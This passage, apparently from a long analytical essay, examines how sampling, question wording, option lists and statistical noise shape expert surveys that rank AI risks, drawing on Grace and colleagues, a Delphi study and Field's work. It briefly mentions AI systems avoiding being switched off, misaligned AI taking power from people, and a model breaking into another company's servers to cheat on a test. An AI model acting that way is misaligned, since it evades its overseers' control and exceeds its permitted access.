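That survey also had an unusually clear rule for invitations. It invited everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and whose email address the team could find, so outsiders can see that it left out groups such as policy staff and company researchers who don't publish. If surveys published their invitation lists, or at least counts of invited people by employer and country, readers could calculate response rates for each group and notice missing schools of thought. This would not correct the bias, but it would have made much of the argument about the Summit easier to resolve. Saeri and colleagues name most of their panellists, as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, but not the 663 people on the tracked lists who did not complete the survey.

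### Who rates which risk

Some surveys let respondents choose which risks to rate, which may affect how those risks rank. In the Delphi study, the 34 panellists who rated environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with pragmatic mitigations, the same as other groups gave to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks. Those 34 people may have known something the rest of the panel didn't, or people who study the environmental costs of AI may be more alarmed about them than equally well-informed outsiders would be. Nobody else rated the severity of that risk, so there are no other answers to compare theirs with.

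O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to stick to their own areas partly to spread any favouritism more evenly. If every specialist adds half a point to their own subject, the ranking stays the same. But specialists in different subjects may not exaggerate equally. A researcher whose next grant depends on showing that a danger is serious has more reason to exaggerate than one with a secure job.

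Specialists can also be less worried than outsiders. Several respondents to the national security survey pointed out that someone who has never tried to grow a pathogen may not realise that this is harder than designing one. A better survey would have each respondent rate their own subject and one or two others chosen at random. The surveyors could then measure how far specialists differ from everyone else on each risk, although they would still have to decide which group to believe.

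### Where respondents come from and who is asking

Researchers' level of worry varies somewhat with where they studied. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. Whether they worked at a university or a company made little difference, and the median was 5% for both groups.

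Researchers from Asia can also be less likely to respond. In one comparison from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), another survey of machine learning researchers, 29% of non-respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of respondents. The gap was much smaller among everyone the team contacted in 2019, at 43% and 39%.

In the Delphi study, only 17 of the 211 panellists who gave a region were in Asia. A panel with more people in Asia might have given higher probabilities overall. The 10% and 5% figures are for AI as a whole, so they don't show whether such a panel would also have ranked the risks differently. The 17 panellists in Asia are too few to show this either, since each rated only some of the 24 risks.

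Organisers and funders could also influence a sample, but there is little direct evidence that they have. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for AI safety research, funded the 2023 survey. Two employees of the Delphi study's funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, co-authored the paper, but two people on a panel of 272 could hardly have changed the results.

The funder more plausibly affects who agrees to take part. The Future of Life Institute paid for the national security survey, and a retired general who thinks talk of superintelligence is nonsense may be less willing to help with it than one who agrees with the institute. This would be easy to test by naming the funder in a random half of the invitations and telling everyone else only after they had agreed to take part.

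### Isn't selection the point of an expert survey?

Specialists' knowledge is a good answer to much of this criticism. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because distinguishing between 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. For the same reason, we ask engineers rather than a random sample of the public whether a bridge can carry a train, and we don't call their greater knowledge bias. If people who have studied AI risk worry about it more, that may be because they understand it better.

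This is a convincing reason to ask specialists, but AI safety differs from bridge engineering in two ways. Engineers find out they were wrong when a bridge fails, but no one has yet seen an AI catastrophe of the kind these surveys ask about. People can also become structural engineers without believing that bridges are about to collapse, whereas few would spend a career trying to prevent loss of control if they thought it impossible. Choosing respondents for their expertise can therefore also select for their existing views about the risk.

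*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked at the link between knowledge and concern. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

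People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

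That may be true, but the correlation doesn't show what causes what. Learning about instrumental convergence could make people worry, people who already worry could be more likely to read about it, or a third factor, such as having friends who work on AI safety, could lead to both. The paper describes the link as strong, but a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

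Even that correlation may come partly from the few safety researchers in the sample. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and their job is to know these ideas. The published occupation percentages are consistent with a sample of 86 people, which would include eight safety researchers. This group was far less likely than the academics or engineers to think the risks overstated.

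Field also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing cause. Participants read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but it is weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

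The larger survey by Grace and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic should improve predictions, but that people may also think about it because they are already concerned. The paper also reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, but only 34% of those who had not, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. However, another of its tables gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group were above 10%, so the 9% and 5% figures for extinction are safer to quote.

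A stronger test would follow the same people over time, such as students required to take a course on AI safety. If their concern rose, knowledge would be a likely cause. If it rose for loss of control but not for engineered viruses, that would suggest knowledge can also change the ranking.

Even if knowledge does explain the concern, it is unclear whose knowledge should count. In Field's sample, the most concerned people knew more about AI safety but slightly less about everyday machine learning methods. A virologist is well placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus, and a security engineer is well placed to judge whether it could break into a power company. But ranking the two dangers requires judging both, and neither is an expert on the other's subject.

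## How does the wording of the question change the ranking?

Two surveys of the same people could produce different rankings if their questions were worded differently. The best way to measure this effect is to split a sample in half at random and give each half a different wording. The halves then hold much the same views, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. Most of these experiments concern medicine or American politics. They show how much wording can matter, but not how far it has shifted any particular ranking of AI risks.

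### Merging and splitting the options

Suppose 100 people each choose the AI risk that worries them most, and 30 choose autonomous systems, 22 cyber misuse and 20 CBRN threats. The other 28 are split among several less popular options. The surveyor could have written the list of options in two other ways.

| Option | Original list | Cyber and CBRN merged | Autonomous systems divided |
|---|---|---|---|
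| Autonomous systems | 30 | 30 | 16 (sudden loss of control) and 14 (gradual loss of control) |
| Cyber misuse | 22 | 42 (as "misuse") | 22 |
| CBRN | 20 | included above | 20 |
| All smaller options | 28 | 28 | 28 |

Autonomous systems rank highest on the first list, misuse on the second and cyber misuse on the third, although nobody has changed their mind. The merged figure might even exceed 42, because a person who feared autonomous systems slightly more than either cyber misuse or CBRN could still fear those two threats combined more, and would switch to "misuse" if the list included it.

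A top-three question is more complicated because one person can pick both of the merged options. After the merger, that person counts only once:

merged share = cyber share + CBRN share − share who picked both

If 50% of respondents pick cyber misuse and 45% pick CBRN, the share picking a merged option could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if everyone who picked CBRN also picked cyber, 65% if 30% of respondents picked both, and 95% if nobody did. Merging also frees a choice for each person who picked both, which can raise the scores of other options.

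The Institute for Security and Technology's survey had a single merged option for adversarial misuse, which 72% of national security practitioners put in their top three. Splitting it could have changed the ranking. Suppose everyone who picked it would have picked "cyber weapons", "biological weapons" or both from a longer list. The two shares would then add up to at least 72%, so the larger would be at least 36%. If each got 40%, with 8% of respondents picking both, automated disinformation would rank first. It got 51% in the real survey and would still have 43% if all of that 8% dropped it to make room. The Delphi panel's top concern, an option that combined weapons and cyberattacks, might also have lost its lead if the team had divided it.

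### Why a divided risk can seem more likely

Splitting a risk into separate options divides its supporters when respondents can pick only one, but when they estimate probabilities instead, it often raises the total they give to the parts.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained this by arguing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. A description gains "support" from whatever evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of one hypothesis, H, as opposed to an alternative, A, is then:

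P(H rather than A) = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A)

Suppose a respondent finds 4 units of support each for "misuse" and "autonomous systems", and so gives each 50%. If the surveyor replaces "misuse" with "a cyberattack or an engineered disease", the respondent may think of scenarios they had not considered before. If support for misuse rises to 6 units, the respondent will give it 60% and autonomous systems 40%, although neither danger has changed.

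Experts also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". For the other half, the list also included appendicitis and two other diagnoses. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" got a total of 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

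In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The physicians apparently gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to the unnamed alternatives. People could make the same mistake when a survey asks them about one AI catastrophe at a time.

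Respondents may also be drawn towards giving every option an equal share. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) suggested that people start from an even split and then adjust too little. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, built a similar idea into a model of expert surveys. Leaving out the model's other parts, for a list of n options it comes to roughly:

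stated probability = w × (1 ÷ n) + (1 − w) × actual belief

Here w, which runs from 0 to 1, is the strength of the pull toward an equal split among the options. Suppose someone believes the next AI disaster has a 40% chance of coming from autonomous systems and a 60% chance of coming from misuse, and w is 0.5. With two options, this person gives autonomous systems 45%. If the surveyor divides misuse into cyber, biological and chemical attacks, there are four options, and that figure drops to 32.5%.

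The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers by Clarke and colleagues may have had this problem. Three of its six options described misaligned AI, so a respondent with no opinion who spread the probability evenly would have given those three a total of 50%, exactly the median total the survey found. This could be a coincidence, since most respondents did not spread their answers evenly and the median for misuse was well below an even one-sixth share. But a list with one scenario for misaligned AI and three for misuse might well have produced a lower total for misaligned AI.

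Fox and Clemen found that the effect weakens as people know more about a subject, although even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Knowledge of AI may offer less protection than usual, because the dangers being ranked have little or no track record. The effect also varies with the task. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several earlier experiments with 603 Americans and found support for the effect, but described it as more nuanced and context-dependent than they had expected.

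### Lists and open questions

In 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published an experiment on what Americans considered the country's most important problem. Some respondents answered in their own words. Others chose from four problems that people rarely named unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. They could also name a different problem. Only 2.4% of the first group named any of the four, compared with 60% of the second. The share naming the quality of schools rose from about 1% to 32%.

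Inviting respondents to name something else made surprisingly little difference. Most people seem to treat a list as the set of answers the surveyor wants, or they choose the best option on it. An "other" box therefore cannot make up for leaving a risk off the list.

Lists can also leave out most of what people would have said. *3.5.2 Wiki surveys*, a section of the online social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes an experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser on what people most want from a job. Nearly 60% of the open-ended answers fit none of the five options on the closed list.

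This doesn't make open questions better than lists. A short list that included extinction would probably have produced a much higher figure than the 3% for existential risk in University College London's open question, but neither number would be the true level of concern. Geer's experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991) gives some reason to trust open answers, since it found that, on balance, they reflect concerns that are important to people. Schuman and Presser found no strong evidence that open questions were superior. But in a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, they argued that surveyors still need them when events are moving quickly or new kinds of answer may emerge. Both conditions apply to AI risk. For example, a list written in early 2026 might have had no obvious option for a model that broke into another company's servers to cheat on a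 test.

A sensible compromise is to ask the open question first and show the list afterwards. If the list came first, respondents would mostly repeat what they had just read.

### The order of options and questions

People who read a long list may settle on an early option that seems good enough, while people who hear one read aloud may remember the last option best. Researchers usually address this by showing the options in a different random order to each respondent. Respondents may still favour the top of the list, but every risk has an equal chance of being there. Order effects can also differ within a survey that mixes formats. Most of the national security practitioners answered online, but 16 of the 111 answered in an interview, where the last option might have had an advantage if the interviewer read the list aloud.

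Earlier questions also matter. Prava and colleagues allow for two "carryover" effects in their model, in which a respondent's earlier answers anchor later ones. An expert who has just given cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe may start from 20% when the next question is about engineered viruses. In interviews by Field and colleagues, participants had answered nine questions about automated AI research before the interviewer raised its risks, so they must already have been thinking about the subject. Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, note that question order may matter less when people read the questions themselves than when an interviewer reads them aloud.

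### How far ahead, and whose problem

Changing the time horizon in a question can change which problem ranks first. In September 2009, during a severe economic slump, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly assigned 906 Americans to one of four versions of the "most important problem" question (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011).

| Question wording | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
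|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

A politician could conclude from the answers to the first wording that hardly anyone cared about the environment. With the last wording, the environment was the most common answer, even though the population and the month were the same.

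A larger online experiment with 3,486 people measured the effect of each wording change separately. Asking about the world instead of the country cut mentions of the economy by about 17 percentage points, and asking about the future instead of today cut them by about 14. Adding "if nothing is done to stop it" cut them by another 7. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable difference.

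These results suggest how the AI surveys may differ. The practitioners ranked threats to one country's national security, a wording that probably favours attacks by foreign states and criminals over a loss of control that would affect everyone. The Delphi panel's main scenario assumed that nobody adds new safeguards. This is much like the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it", which Yeager and colleagues added because some people may consider a problem extremely serious but expect society to solve it. An expert who trusts governments to deal with bioterrorism would leave it off a list of likely disasters, but might put it first on a list of what would happen if governments did nothing.

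The time horizon also affects probability estimates. Suppose a catastrophic cyberattack has a 1% chance each year, while a catastrophic loss of control is impossible for five years and then has a 3% chance each year. Over five years, the cyberattack has about a 5% chance and the loss of control has none. Over twenty years, the chances are about 18% for the cyberattack and 37% for the loss of control. Correct answers to a five-year question and a twenty-year question would therefore rank the two risks in opposite orders.

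### How bad it has to be

A threshold for harm works in the same way. The figures below are invented chances of at least one such event in a decade.

| Risk | At least 100 deaths | At least a million deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 20% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| CBRN | 5% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Autonomous systems | 8% | 1% | 0.5% |

Each risk comes first in one column. Real surveys have used thresholds across this range, from 100 deaths in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of research areas to extinction or permanent disempowerment in the Summit survey. If loss of control ranks higher in surveys about extinction than in surveys about large accidents, the two groups of respondents may hold the same views.

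Surveyors can also introduce a threshold after collecting the answers. When people rate their concern on a four-point scale, the surveyor decides whether to report the share who chose the top point or the share who chose either of the top two. A risk that intensely worries a few people ranks above one that moderately worries nearly everyone if the surveyor counts only the top point, but below it if the surveyor counts the top two.

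### Vivid examples

Many options include an example to make their meaning clear, but the example can also make the option more frightening. Lichtenstein and colleagues' *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) explains that people might overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as homicide, and underestimate "quiet killers" because dramatic deaths get more publicity and are easier to remember. An option that mentions an engineered virus may therefore attract more concern than one that mentions "misuse of scientific tools", even if both describe the same danger.

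Naming an unlikely example of a danger can make the danger itself seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked some of their 162 students how likely it was that a girl who loved stuffed animals hated some types of pet. Others judged how likely it was that she hated "horses or some other types of pets", which means the same thing. Few people would expect such a girl to hate horses. Across the study's examples, naming an unlikely case lowered the average estimate from 56% to 45%, while naming a likely one, such as tarantulas, made almost no difference. This contradicts Tversky and Koehler's theory, in which describing an event in more detail can never make it seem less likely.

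An option such as "loss of control, for example a robot uprising" could score lower than plain "loss of control", because the example makes the whole category sound silly. To keep options comparable, a surveyor should give each one an example of similar plausibility and drama, or use no examples.

### The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, included several wording tests in its October 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. The journal version of the resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared in October 2025.

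A random group of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The choices were none, a little, substantial and extreme. The last column below gives each scenario's place in the paper's chart, which runs from most to least extreme concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Place in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 1st |
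| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% | 2nd |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | 3rd |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 5th |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 4th |
| A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe | Between 30% and 71% | 7th |
| AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power and leave people less say in decisions | Between 30% and 71% | 10th |

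Engineered viruses tie for third place on one measure and rank fifth on the other, behind inequality. Misaligned AI ranks lower on both, but the team divided it into a sudden scenario and a gradual one, so anyone concerned about both had no single option that covered them. In describing the sudden scenario, the team also suggested that the system might develop and use powerful weapons, which makes it similar to the virus scenario.

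None of the eleven scenarios was specifically about cyberattacks. A respondent worried about them could have counted hacking software as a "powerful tool" or written in cyberattacks under "other", but only 115 people, fewer than one in ten, wrote anything there. The survey therefore can't rank cyber misuse against the other two risks. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether a respondent found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

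The survey's best-known results concern extinction. Everyone answered a question about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assumed such machines would one day exist and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three direct questions about extinction.

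| What respondents judged | Share giving at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five possible outcomes | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same result | 51% |

The 100-year limit should lower the figure, since it excludes extinction after that. The last question covers only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. Yet more people gave it at least 10%. The four-point gap is small enough to be chance, but it is also what Tversky and Koehler would predict if naming a mechanism makes the danger easier to imagine. The median answer was 10% for this question and 5% for the other three, so a journalist could have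 reported either figure as the chance of extinction from the same survey.

Questions about timing produced much larger gaps. Some respondents named the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Others estimated the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers implied 34 years. Averaging the two approaches gave 2047. When the team asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the forecast was 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the difference.

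In a more extreme case, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI in two different ways, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other very unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with numbers, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

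One wording test found no effect. Respondents answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, but only half of them saw reducing bias in AI systems listed as an example of such research. The two groups gave practically the same answers, and 70% of all respondents to the question wanted the field to have more priority. Respondents seem to be less sensitive to wording when they already have a firm view and the change is small.

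All these levels reflect what researchers thought in October 2023. The forecast of 2047 was already 13 years earlier than the one in the team's 2022 survey, and AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey. The differences between the wordings are more likely to last, because they come from how people answer questions.

### The argument over its framing

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections to an AI survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected an "AI-doomer" perspective and focused on how much to worry instead of supporting a careful analysis of each risk. He also objected to questions that required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which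 not every researcher accepts.

The assumption does limit what the long-run question can show. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible but would be disastrous could give a high probability of disaster while expecting none. But the long-run question produced the lowest figure, 38%, and the three direct questions, which did not include the assumption, produced higher ones. A more likely source of inflation is that the direct questions described a single terrible outcome without listing the alternatives, as in the heart attack experiment. The long-run question listed four less terrible outcomes beside the worst one.

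Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent present-day problems. He was right that the questions were vague, since even the one that named a mechanism, human inability to control AI, didn't describe what the AI could do or how people would lose control of it. His complaint about distraction applies better to the headlines than to the questionnaire, because the eleven scenarios included bias and inequality, and respondents worried most about false information.

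Other critics pointed to the funding AI Impacts has received from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. She defended the extinction questions by saying it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. In her view, surveys need not ask only about this, but at least one should.

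Grace's defence justifies asking the question, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection that respondents gave quick guesses without having to explain them. The paper largely concedes this, describing the respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and treating the large framing effects as evidence that their answers are not an accurate guide. The objection is weaker against the survey's main finding, that many AI researchers don't dismiss extinction. Under all four wordings, at least 38% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more.

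### From the size of a danger to the next pound

Perhaps the most important choice of wording is whether to ask how dangerous a risk is or where more effort should go. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered both kinds of question about a problem described by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an advanced system gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. A majority (54%) called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

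Those answers are consistent, because the value of extra work depends on tractability and existing effort as well as the size of the danger. O'Brien and colleagues combined importance with tractability but did not separately score existing effort, which can change the ranking.

Suppose one danger has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths and already receives £100 million a year. Doubling that budget would prevent 10% of the deaths, saving 100 lives for an extra £100 million. A second danger has an expected toll of 200 deaths and receives £10 million a year. Doubling its budget would prevent 20% of the deaths, saving 40 lives for an extra £10 million. On average, each extra million pounds saves one life if spent on the first danger and four if spent on the second, although the first is five times as deadly.

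This advantage would disappear as funding grew. If each further doubling of spending prevented another 20% of the remaining deaths, raising spending on the second danger from £20 million to £40 million would save 32 lives, or 1.6 per million pounds. Doubling it again to £80 million would save about 26 lives for the extra £40 million, or roughly 0.6 per million, and the money would do more good in the first area. A survey about where to put extra resources can go out of date as soon as funders act on its results, even if the dangers have not changed.

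Wording can affect answers about spending in the same way as answers about risk. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping options differently changes how people divide money among beneficiaries, although less so for people with relevant experience or strong preferences. A funder who splits a budget evenly among the listed options gives misuse half if the form lists "autonomous systems" and "misuse", but four-fifths if it lists autonomous systems, cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

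Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect on medical decisions. They gave 148 medical students one of two descriptions of a patient with a fever and a headache, both of which said that many diagnoses were possible. Among students whose description named only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those whose description also named four more serious possibilities.

To find out where the next million pounds should go, researchers would need to tell respondents how much funding each area already receives, specify the extra budget and ask how much harm it would prevent in each area. Few experts could answer that confidently for all three risks, but they would at least be answering the same question.

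## When is a difference in rank more than noise?

Even when a survey puts a well-worded question to the right people, its ranking can depend on differences too small to mean anything. A ranked list doesn't show whether first place is far ahead of second or barely ahead.

The Delphi study's five most severe risks had mean severities of 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44 out of 5, so only 0.05 separates first place from fifth. One expert's score changes by 0.05 if they move 5 of their 100 percentage points from "substantial" to "severe", and few people could explain why they put 25 points on a level instead of 20. By contrast, when experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by at least 0.36, about seven times the gap between first and fifth.

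The study's own summaries select different risks from this list. A headline from the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization as the most severe risks, but leaves out power centralization, which was 0.02 behind. The executive summary by Saeri and colleagues includes power centralization and false information but omits competitive dynamics, which tied for first.

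### Overlapping intervals

The same five risks differ more in their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe, but those estimates are also uncertain.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
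| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Dangerous capabilities ranked first by half a point, but the widths of the top two intervals imply that the true difference could be anything from a lead of about 8 points to a deficit of about 7. This calculation treats the two groups of raters as separate, although some experts probably belonged to both.

The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%, but the P value for the difference is about 0.01. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 1% of the time. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list concluding that two results don't differ because their intervals overlap as a common mistake. In their example, the same kind of calculation gives a P value of 0.03 for intervals of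 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which also overlap.

Requiring that two confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test because it adds their margins of error together. Two independent estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by their full margins in opposite directions, so two margins of 5 points combine to about 7 points, not 10. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of statistical methods for ecology, checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to a proper test at the usual 5% level.

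According to Greenland and colleagues, when two groups are separate, the P value for the difference between them is below 0.05 if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and above 0.05 if one interval contains the other group's estimate. The second case applies to dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the study gives no good reason to put either first.

### Comparing each expert with themselves

When the same people rate both risks, an analyst can subtract one answer from the other for each person. Suppose four experts give risk A a 4%, 12%, 24% and 44% chance of causing a catastrophe, and give risk B 2%, 9%, 20% and 41%. The averages are 21% and 18%, and each has a wide margin of error because the experts disagree so much. But each expert rates A 2 to 4 points higher than B. The confidence interval for the average difference runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points, which excludes zero.

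The Delphi study doesn't report how many of the 84 experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks also rated dangerous capabilities, and the number could be anywhere from zero to 84. The team has published its data, so an analyst could compare the two ratings from each expert who gave both. That comparison would cover only people who claimed knowledge of both subjects, and they may differ from the rest of the panel. Even if they consistently rated one risk half a point higher, that gap would hardly justify treating the two dangers differently.

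### Fifty-seven people against forty-six

In the Delphi study's top-three question, 26.8% of respondents chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. If 213 people answered, that is 57 people against 46, and the risks in second to fifth place were chosen by 50, 47, 46 and 46 people. Second place and fifth are therefore four people apart.

To test the lead of 57 over 46, score each respondent +1 if they chose only weapons, −1 if they chose only dangerous capabilities, and 0 if they chose both or neither. The average score is the lead, and its variance is:

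variance of the lead = (p1 + p2 − 2p12 − (p1 − p2)²) ÷ n

Here p1 and p2 are the shares who chose each risk, p12 is the share who chose both, and n is the number of respondents. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. People who chose both don't favour either risk, so the lead varies less by chance when more people choose both.

The paper doesn't give p12, but it must lie between zero and 21.6%.

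| People who chose both | Lead of weapons and cyberattacks, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1 to 14.5 points |
| 12 | −3.0 to 13.3 points |
| 36 | 0.1 to 10.2 points |
| 46 | 2.2 to 8.1 points |

If the two choices were unrelated, about 12 people would have chosen both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The lead becomes distinguishable from chance only if at least 36 of the 46 people who chose dangerous capabilities also chose weapons. This is possible because the categories overlap, but that much agreement would be remarkable with 24 risks to choose from. Even if all 272 panellists had answered, the interval would still include zero if the choices were unrelated.

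The Institute for Security and Technology's survey has a clearer winner. In it, 72% of practitioners put adversarial misuse in their top three and 51% put automated disinformation there. These shares add up to 123%, so at least 23% must have chosen both. That minimum overlap gives the widest interval for the lead, about 5 to 37 points if all 111 people answered, so first place is not just noise. Second place is less certain, because disinformation's lead over the two options chosen by 39% each could be chance if few people chose disinformation together with either of them.

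A large sample doesn't guarantee a clear order either. In University College London's survey of AI researchers, 10.6% of 3,718 answers mentioned malicious use and 9.9% mentioned misuse. That gap could be chance unless about four-fifths of the answers that mentioned misuse also mentioned malicious use. But malicious use is clearly ahead of misinformation, which 8.8% of answers mentioned.

### How three raters can decide a place

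The survey of research areas by O'Brien and colleagues had far fewer answers for each item. CBRN evaluations ranked second out of 76 areas, with averages of 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, each based on ratings from three people. The importance ratings must have been 5, 5 and 4, since no other three whole numbers up to 5 give that average.

One person's choice between "agree" (4) and "strongly agree" (5) could have put CBRN evaluations in first or fifth place. If one of the people who gave a 5 had given a 4, the average would have been 4.33 and the area's score would have fallen from 20.22 to 18.78, putting it fifth, behind cyber evaluations at 19.13. If the person who gave a 4 had given a 5, the score would have risen to 21.67, putting it first.

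Nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth. Changing one of their importance ratings by a point would not have changed that rank. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden capabilities, which ranked sixth, and their answers varied the least of any area that O'Brien and colleagues list as having strong agreement. A funder could reasonably be more confident in that sixth place than in the second place of CBRN evaluations.

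O'Brien and colleagues called their results "directional". This is fair, but their numbered list gives the opinions of three people the same prominence as those of sixteen.

Medical league tables have a similar problem when a clinic has treated few patients. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* describes a remedy called "expected rank", which moves uncertain results towards the middle of the table. Two of the 13 Dutch clinics had the same pregnancy rate, 28.4% per treatment cycle, but the one with 654 cycles had an expected rank of 5.1, while the one with 285 cycles had 6.5, closer to the middle rank of 7. A similar adjustment to the research survey would probably lower the rank of CBRN evaluations more than that of the oversight of agents.

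### First choices, top threes and points

When respondents rank risks, which risk comes first can also depend on how the surveyor combines the rankings. Suppose ten people rank their top three risks as follows.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Autonomous systems | Cyber misuse | CBRN |
| 3 | Cyber misuse | Disinformation | CBRN |
| 3 | Disinformation | Job losses | CBRN |

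The surveyor could count first places, count how many people put each risk in their top three, or give three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

| Risk | First places | Top-three choices | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
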